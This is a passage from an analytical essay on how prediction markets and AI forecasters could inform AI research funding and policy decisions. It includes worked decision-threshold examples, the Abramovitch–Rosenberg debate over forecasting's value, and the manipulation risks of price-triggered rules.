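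Combining different models should help, so some designers include one whose errors differ from the others'. But adding more forecasters is not enough. In the summer FutureEval tournament, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The larger team probably did worse mainly because it included many weak bots.

A market can correct shared errors in a way that a simple average can't, because anyone who notices an error can profit by betting against it. This works only if someone has independent information and the market is liquid enough to reward them. The reasoning can also become circular if AI forecasters read market prices and traders bet according to the AI forecasts. The prices and forecasts would then appear to confirm each other even if neither reflected any new evidence.

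### Markets as a test and a reward

Live markets remain one of the best ways to test AI forecasters. Developers often test their systems on questions that have already resolved, but a model may have seen the answer in training or find it in a search. Using contracts on future events avoids both problems. The market price is also a harder standard to beat than always answering 50%, as long as researchers report whether the AI could see the price.

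Markets can also make it profitable to use AI forecasters on neglected questions. An expert could expect to make $31 from the thin order book described earlier, which is poor pay for an afternoon of research but a good return on an AI forecast that costs $8. Cheap AI research could therefore make small subsidised markets on AI safety much more accurate, and everyone could see the resulting price for free.

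The subsidy would mostly pay for better use of public information, since an AI forecaster that searches the web cannot learn an unannounced release date or the result of a confidential safety test.

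## When should a market price change a research or policy decision?

More accurate prices are worth paying for only if they change what somebody does. There are few documented cases of this in AI research or policy, and people with years of experience in forecasting disagree about what to conclude from that.

### The dispute over forecasting's value

Marcus Abramovitch was the top-ranked trader on Manifold for about a year and won some real-money bets on AI. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (April 2026), he estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He found almost no evidence that this had led to better decisions. By contrast, he wrote, the movement can point to about 200,000 lives saved from malaria and to AI laws that have passed or nearly passed. He also thinks that if forecasts were very useful,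 funders would mainly pay forecasting teams or subsidise markets on important questions, but most of the money has gone to platforms and tools.

Abramovitch's total is rough, and little of the spending tested prediction markets. By his figures, Manifold received about $6 million, while the Forecasting Research Institute received tens of millions for surveys, tournaments and other research. He also listed the Swift Centre among the groups that had received millions, but one of its forecasters replied that the centre had earned most of its money from clients.

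Josh Rosenberg, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, replied that much of the benefit is confidential. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up model capabilities and had advised senior US national security officials. His best public example concerns Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's impact did not depend on those benchmarks. Rosenberg says these findings partly inspired the grantmaker to invite proposals for better benchmarks.

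The same forecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on several benchmarks. Their forecasts still gave the grantmaker good reason to fund new benchmarks, because these were worth funding whether the old ones stayed useful for two years or four.

Rosenberg also admits that he has been "underwhelmed" by the accuracy of experts and superforecasters on AI capabilities. He thinks forecasts are most useful alongside detailed research reports, which often do not exist, and he is unsure whether forecasting research will have enough impact in future. He criticizes prediction markets because they have no good way to forecast a policy's effects, give people little reason to forecast distant or unlikely events, and discourage traders from sharing their reasons. His reply therefore supports paying experts to forecast, but gives little support for relying on market prices.

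Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the private cases, and asked how much each decision was worth and how much more likely the institute had made it. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Rosenberg said that the institute shares its case studies mainly with funders, which leaves outsiders unable to check them. The economist Eva Vivalt wrote there that organisations that together spend over $100 billion a year are interested in forecasts, but she expects the vast majority of interested organisations to do nothing substantive with them.

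The clearest example of market prices affecting a decision came from Oliver Habryka, who helps run the Lighthaven conference venue. He used markets on nuclear war to set thresholds for evacuating the venue and to decide how many emergency supplies to keep. He also built a website that would text its subscribers if the market probability of a nuclear launch went above 90%. Habryka also follows markets on Anthropic's safety policy and security commitments, but he did not name a decision they had changed. Abramovitch found the nuclear example interesting but did not change his mind.

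Scott Alexander had expected large markets on world events to transform society, but in January he wrote in *Mantic Monday* (Alexander, 2026), "I don't feel revolutionized." Polymarket gave a 20% chance that Ali Khamenei would lose power in Iran by the end of the month. Alexander trusted the figure and found it useful for judging how serious the protests there were, but he struggled to think of anyone who would act on it.

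Alexander suggested several explanations. News sources rarely quote the prices, and perhaps only a few officials would change their plans if the chance of an event were 40% instead of 20%. The benefits might be real but too spread out to notice. Or exchanges might not offer markets on the right questions, such as whether the AI bubble will pop or whether selling American chips to China will help China win the AI race.

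By October, Polymarket had a price on the AI bubble bursting. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026), investors who were waiting for a year-end crash before buying were betting against the market's traders. But investors deciding whether to wait would also need to know how far shares might fall in a crash and how much they might rise while they waited.

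### What governments and AI companies have done with forecasts

The best-studied government example is the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which US intelligence agencies launched on a classified network in 2010, using points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market.

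Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews, including analysts' lack of a career incentive to use the forecasts. A lack of interest in numerical probabilities came up in 56%, and doubt or ignorance about the forecasts' accuracy in 48%. Only 8% mentioned that the platforms were hard to use or understand. No agency wanted to run the market permanently, and its funding ended in 2020.

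All the interviewees already knew about the forecasting platforms, so their views may not be typical. But if they were right, a more liquid or more accurate market would have solved only part of the problem. The study also does not show that using the forecasts would have led to better decisions, since hardly anyone used them.

Britain has a similar programme, Cosmic Bazaar, which is a forecasting tournament rather than a market. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* reported that 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made over 10,000 forecasts in about the programme's first year. In 2023, Cosmic Bazaar began comparing forecasts on science and technology with INFER, an American crowd forecasting programme, according to INFER (2023).

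INFER later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which produced the forecasts most relevant to AI policy. RAND (2024) describes questions about whether China could make advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. Researchers compared the crowd's answers with those of RAND's analysts and hoped to use the forecasts in proposals for keeping the United States ahead in AI. RAND does not report that any policy changed as a result. According to RAND's archive, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts before the programme closed.

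*The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* notes that Google DeepMind hired forecasters from the Swift Centre and that OpenAI hired some for its work on GPT-4. It argues that readers learn little from the published results because they omit the forecasters' reasoning. The companies may have learned much more because hired forecasters, unlike a public market, can explain their answers and might see confidential information.

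Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, but the closure is not good evidence that it stopped finding forecasts useful. It still makes some forecasting grants through other funds, and it says its grantmakers often predict the results of their own grants to test and improve their judgement.

Prediction markets may already be more useful for economics than for AI. *3 Good Things Prediction Markets Can Do For Us*, an article by the advocacy group Consumer Choice Center, quotes a February 2026 Federal Reserve study that called market forecasts "valuable to both researchers and policymakers". Economists can regularly check forecasts of inflation and jobs against official monthly figures, but no such series exists for the AI questions that matter most.

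### When a price can change a choice

*Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* observes that forecasts do not automatically lead to action. One way to connect the two is to work out, before looking at the price, the probability at which the best choice would change. Suppose a grantmaker can fund only one of two research programmes. Programme A studies how to supervise AI systems that do AI research, so it is most valuable if such research is automated soon. Programme B is slower and more general. The grantmaker values them as follows:

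| | AI research is automated by 2029 | It is not |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 10 | 2 |
| Programme B | 4 | 5 |

If *p* is the chance of automation by 2029, programme A is worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*, on average. Programme B is worth 5 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one third, so the grantmaker should choose A above that point and B below it.

| Chance of automation by 2029 | Value of A | Value of B | Better choice |
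|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.4 | 4.7 | B |
| 40% | 5.2 | 4.6 | A |
| 50% | 6.0 | 4.5 | A |
| 60% | 6.8 | 4.4 | A |

This grantmaker should switch programmes if the market price rises from 30% to 40%. A rise from 50% to 60% wouldn't affect her decision, though it might make headlines because automation would have become more likely than not.

The average loss from choosing the wrong programme is nine times the distance between *p* and one third. If the true chance is 30% and she chooses A, she loses 0.3 on average. If it is 10%, she loses 2.1. So when her estimate is close to one third, an error of two or three points matters little, but she should worry about whether it could be off by 20.

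A precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above *C*/*L*. A $1 million precaution against a $20 million loss is worth taking if that chance is above 5%. *C* should also include the harm from a false alarm. Abramovitch fears, for example, that AI safety advocates will lose credibility if the fast progress in the *AI 2027* scenario does not happen.

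### What a forecast is worth

The grantmaker can use the same numbers to work out how much to pay for a forecast. Suppose she thinks the chance of automation is 25%, so she plans to fund programme B. She expects a new market on the question to settle at either 10% or 40%, with equal probability, and she would trust it completely. At 10% she would still fund B. At 40% she would switch to A and gain 0.6. The forecast is therefore worth 0.3 on average, half of 0.6.

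If each unit of value is worth $100,000 to her, that is $30,000. Knowing for certain whether automation will happen would be worth $150,000, which is the most she should pay for any forecast on the question. If she expected the market to settle at 20% or 30% instead, its forecast would be worth nothing to her, however accurate, because she would fund B either way.

She could subsidise a market using the market-maker formula from the discussion of thin trading. With *b* set at $10,000, she would lose at most about $6,900, which would be good value if the market price were worth $30,000 to her. But if there were only a one-in-ten chance that well-informed people would trade, the expected benefit would be about $3,000, and she might do better to pay for a few days of research.

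Abramovitch asked the Forecasting Research Institute to make essentially this calculation. The calculation also shows why trading volume is a poor guide to usefulness, since millions of dollars in bets on which AI model will be best next month may produce an excellent forecast that no funder or official needs.

### From the contract to the decision

The event in a contract is rarely the event that matters to the decision. Suppose a grantmaker's decision depends on automation, and the closest contract is Kalshi's on whether any company will announce AGI before 2029, which traded at 64% in June. An announcement and automation can each happen without the other, so the grantmaker has to estimate how likely automation is with and without an announcement.

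Suppose she thinks automation is 45% likely if a company makes the announcement and 15% likely if none does. Her overall estimate is then 0.64 × 45% + 0.36 × 15%, or about 34%, so she should narrowly prefer programme A. If the price rose ten points to 74%, her estimate would rise only three points, to 37%.

Her own assumptions matter more than the price. If automation is only 40% likely after an announcement, her estimate falls to 31% and she should choose B. Finding out how companies use the term "AGI" would therefore be more useful than watching the price every day.

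### Combining a price with other evidence

A strategist will usually have other evidence too, such as a benchmark trend or an expert survey. A common way to combine two estimates is to take a weighted average of their log-odds:

logit(*P*) = *w* × logit(*m*) + (1 − *w*) × logit(*e*)

Here *m* is the market's probability, *e* is the estimate from other evidence, and *w* is the market's weight, between 0 and 1. Suppose a contract that exactly matches the grantmaker's question trades at 40 cents, while the estimate from trends and interviews is 20%. The log-odds are −0.41 and −1.39. With equal weights, their average is −0.90, or a probability of 29%.

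| Weight on the market | Combined estimate | Better programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | B |
| 25% | 24% | B |
| 50% | 29% | B |
| 75% | 34% | A |
| 100% | 40% | A |

The combined estimate reaches one third when the market's weight is about 71%. The grantmaker therefore only has to decide whether the market should get more weight than that, not exactly how much, and for most AI contracts it probably shouldn't.

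Averaging log-odds handles small probabilities more sensibly than a simple average does. If one source gives 0.1% and another gives 10%, the simple average is about 5%, and it would hardly change if the lower figure were 1%. Averaging the log-odds with equal weights gives about 1%. But a price that is near zero for a bad reason can easily distort this result.

Averaging forecasts assumes that the sources rely on much of the same evidence. If two people start at 50% and independently find evidence that moves each of them to 70%, their combined evidence supports a forecast of about 84%, but any average of their estimates is still 70%. Most people who forecast AI read the same papers and follow the same leaderboards, so averaging is usually the safer choice.

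There is no standard weight for a market price. In its 2023 review of AI timelines, Epoch AI gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23 among forecasts based on judgement, with more for the forecasting group Samotsvety and less for the AI Impacts surveys. Those weights are now dated, because the review came out before most of the evidence on how well these sources predicted AI progress. More recently, *AIA Forecaster* gave the market price a weight of about two-thirds, but that figure comes from liquid markets, and few of the questions resembled one about the date of AGI.

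A market price deserves more weight if it would take a lot of money to move, it has held steady for a week or more, and the contract resolves within months. It deserves less if the people who know most are barred from trading. An expert who looked at the market before answering has already taken the price into account, so their forecast isn't independent of it.

It also helps to know what kind of people made the forecast. In the discussion of Abramovitch's essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why superforecasters had done so much worse than he had at predicting AI's performance on the International Mathematical Olympiad. One reply suggested that they had compared AI with poorly chosen historical cases. Skill at forecasting elections might therefore justify giving forecasters' predictions a lot of weight on whether Congress will pass an AI bill, but not on what next year's models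 will be able to do.

An organisation can test how much weight it gives market prices by recording its own estimate and the market's before each decision, then checking which weight would have given the best Brier score. The result would be mostly luck after five resolved questions but would start to be informative after 50 on varied subjects.

### A benchmark result within months

Suppose a government team tests models for hacking skills using a benchmark on which the best score is 70%. If a model passes 90% by June, the benchmark will no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. A replacement would cost $200,000 to build, and not having one ready would waste $500,000 on tests. The team should start building the replacement if the chance of a model passing 90% by June is above 40%.

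A market gives a 55% chance, and extending the trend gives 75%. Any weighted average of the two is above 40%, so the team should build the replacement without spending time choosing weights. If the replacement cost $300,000, the threshold would be 60%, and the team should hold off only if the market deserved more than 75% of the weight. The team should then ask why traders expect less progress than the trend implies. Perhaps they know that errors in the benchmark make 90% unreachable, or perhaps only a few people have traded.

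A market price is most likely to change a decision when it forecasts a release date. If booking extra testers costs $20,000 and being unprepared for a new model costs $50,000, a testing body should book them once the chance of a release in the coming month passes 40%. A rise from 30% to 50% would be a good reason to book them, provided it came early enough. But the trades before OpenAI's browser launch suggest that the most informed bets may come only a day or two before a release.

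### An AGI date ten years away

The price of a ten-year contract should get little weight, because the cost of tying up money can leave it wrong by tens of percentage points. Shorter-term questions can help. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes how Foretell, the programme that later became INFER, broke three broad scenarios for the AI industry and US–China relations into short-term questions that a crowd could answer.

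Suppose a funder thinks there is a 35% chance of AGI before 2032. She picks an early sign, such as AI completing month-long software projects by the end of 2027. She thinks this sign is 80% likely if AGI will arrive before 2032 and 30% likely if it won't, so its overall probability is 0.35 × 80% + 0.65 × 30%, or 47.5%. By Bayes' rule, she should raise her estimate of AGI before 2032 to 59% if the sign appears and lower it to 13% if it doesn't.

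She can also use the market price before the question resolves. If a liquid market puts the chance of the sign at 65% and she accepts that figure, her estimate of early AGI becomes 0.65 × 59% + 0.35 × 13%, or about 43%. This estimate still depends on her guesses of 80% and 30%, which have not been tested in any market. But the price can be much more accurate than one on AGI itself, because traders are paid within about a year.

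A funder can also split her money between projects suited to different AGI dates. Suppose she has $10 million for urgent work, which is useful only if AGI comes early, and slower work, which is useful only if it comes late. If each doubling of the money spent on either kind adds the same amount of value, the best share for urgent work equals the chance of early AGI. If that chance rose from 50% to 60%, she would move $1 million from slower work to urgent work.

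This differs from the choice between programmes A and B, where the same rise changed nothing. But the gain from moving money is small. Keeping an even split would lose her about as much value as a budget cut of 2%, or $200,000. If value grew with the square root of spending instead, the best share for urgent work would rise from 50% to 69%, and keeping the even split would be equivalent to a budget cut of about 4%. Moving the money makes sense only if closing some projects and starting others costs less than this gain.

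If a funder had reallocated her money when the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved to 2033, and again when it returned to 2030, she would have borne the cost of two changes and ended up with her original plan. She would have done better to review her allocation once a year, using an average of several months' forecasts.

She also has a reason to favour urgent work somewhat more than the probability alone implies. If AGI has not arrived by 2032, she can still increase spending on slower work then, but she can't go back and do the urgent work earlier. However, some slow work, such as training new researchers, has to start years before anyone needs it.

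Forecasts of AI timelines already influence people's careers, as Rosenberg points out. A field of a thousand researchers can divide its work between two timelines more easily than one researcher can split a career between them, but that division disappears if everyone follows the same forecast. A researcher who is unusually good at slow, basic work may therefore be right to keep doing it even when the crowd's forecast moves earlier.

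### A catastrophe

For a catastrophe, the threshold for action is often so low that the exact probability hardly matters. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that would cost $10 billion. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the attack is above 0.2%. If a contract on the attack trades at 2 cents, implying a 2% chance, the safeguard would be worth buying even if traders were overestimating the risk fourfold.

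If the safeguard would prevent only one attack in 20, the threshold rises to 2%. The price then can't determine the decision, because a contract at 2 cents is poor evidence of whether the true chance is 1% or 3%. Most of the uncertainty is about how well the safeguard works, which an ordinary market doesn't measure. Rosenberg says decision-makers often find forecasts of such effects the most helpful, for example how much a safeguard would reduce the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

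A market price for extinction deserves no weight because nobody could collect the winnings. Including it can do harm. If experts estimate a 5% chance of extinction and the contract trades at 0.1 cents, giving the price 30% of the weight lowers the combined estimate to about 1.6%, even though the price contains no evidence that the experts are wrong.

Nuclear war is an intermediate case. A reader of Abramovitch's essay guessed that a nuclear attack on one major city would have at least a 25% chance of leading to a wider collapse that made money worthless. If that chance were 25%, a contract on an attack with a true probability of 10% would trade at about 7.7 cents. Someone who wants to evacuate when the probability reaches 10% should therefore leave when the price reaches about 8 cents, if nothing else distorts it.

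Habryka's text alert at 90% is best understood as fast news that a launch has probably happened or is about to. That threshold would be far too high for deciding when to leave a city. Someone who thinks being caught in an attack would be 50 times as bad as the trouble of leaving for a weekend should leave when the chance of an attack on their own city passes 2%.

### Rules triggered by a price

A government might want to commit in advance to a rule, such as pausing AI training whenever the price of a disaster contract passes a set level. This would stop officials from explaining away bad news. It would also give people a reason to distort the price, which is cheap to do in a small market.

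People might also interfere with whatever decides the contract. Polymarket had a contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, based on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Alexander describes how someone edited the map a few hours before the deadline to falsely show the town as captured. The contract paid out, and the false advance disappeared from the map. The institute called the edit unapproved and dismissed a staff member. Fortune (2026) also reports that gamblers sent death threats to a journalist who had covered an Iranian missile attack on Israel. An AI safety tester whose report decided both a large bet and a national pause would face pressure from gamblers and companies.

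Even with honest traders, a rule that ties policy to a market price can make an accurate price impossible. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a major AI incident occurs, and a government will pause training if the contract's price reaches 20 cents. The chance of an incident is 30% without a pause and 5% with one. At 20 cents or more, the pause happens and the chance is 5%, so the price is too high. Below 20 cents, there is no pause and the chance is 30%, so the price is too low. Traders would probably keep the price near 20 cents, and they would do the same if the chance without a pause were 60%, so officials could no longer tell from the price how dangerous the situation is.

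A market price can be correct if the government responds to it gradually. Suppose the chance of a pause rises steadily from zero at a price of 10 cents to certainty at 30 cents. The price then settles at about 19 cents, where a pause is about 44% likely. But that 19% risk already includes the effect of the government's likely response, so anyone who read it as the risk of doing nothing would underestimate that risk by 11 points.

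The government could instead use a conditional market that refunds all bets if it pauses training. Honest traders would price the incident at 30 cents, matching its 30% chance without a pause, but that price would trigger the pause and cancel their bets. A manipulator could also trigger a pause when the risk is only 3%, by pushing the price up to 20 cents, and get a full refund.

Other decision rules can make a false alarm come true. Suppose a funder will withdraw its grant from a safety team if the market price of the team closing passes 50 cents. The team has a 20% chance of closing if it keeps the grant and an 80% chance if it loses it. A price of 20 cents is therefore correct if the funder stays, and 80 cents is correct if it withdraws. Someone who buys shares until the price rises from 20 cents to 51 can trigger the withdrawal, which makes each share worth 80 cents. Most manipulators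 expect to lose money, but this one profits by harming the team.

Letting a price trigger a review, in which people can look for the cause, is safer than letting it trigger a decision directly. Habryka's text message works this way, since the people who receive it still decide what to do. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, a panel speaker wanted predictions to "take me up to the point of decision", with human judgement and responsibility from there on. To make manipulation more expensive, the review could wait until the price has stayed above the threshold for a week, on more than one exchange if possible, though an urgent danger would need a faster check.

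Officials should still write down in advance what they would do at different probabilities, because otherwise they can dismiss any forecast they dislike. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes a formal way for policymakers to request forecasts, followed by reviews of how the forecasts influenced decisions and what happened next. If funders did the same and published the results, Abramovitch and Rosenberg could argue about cases they can both check.
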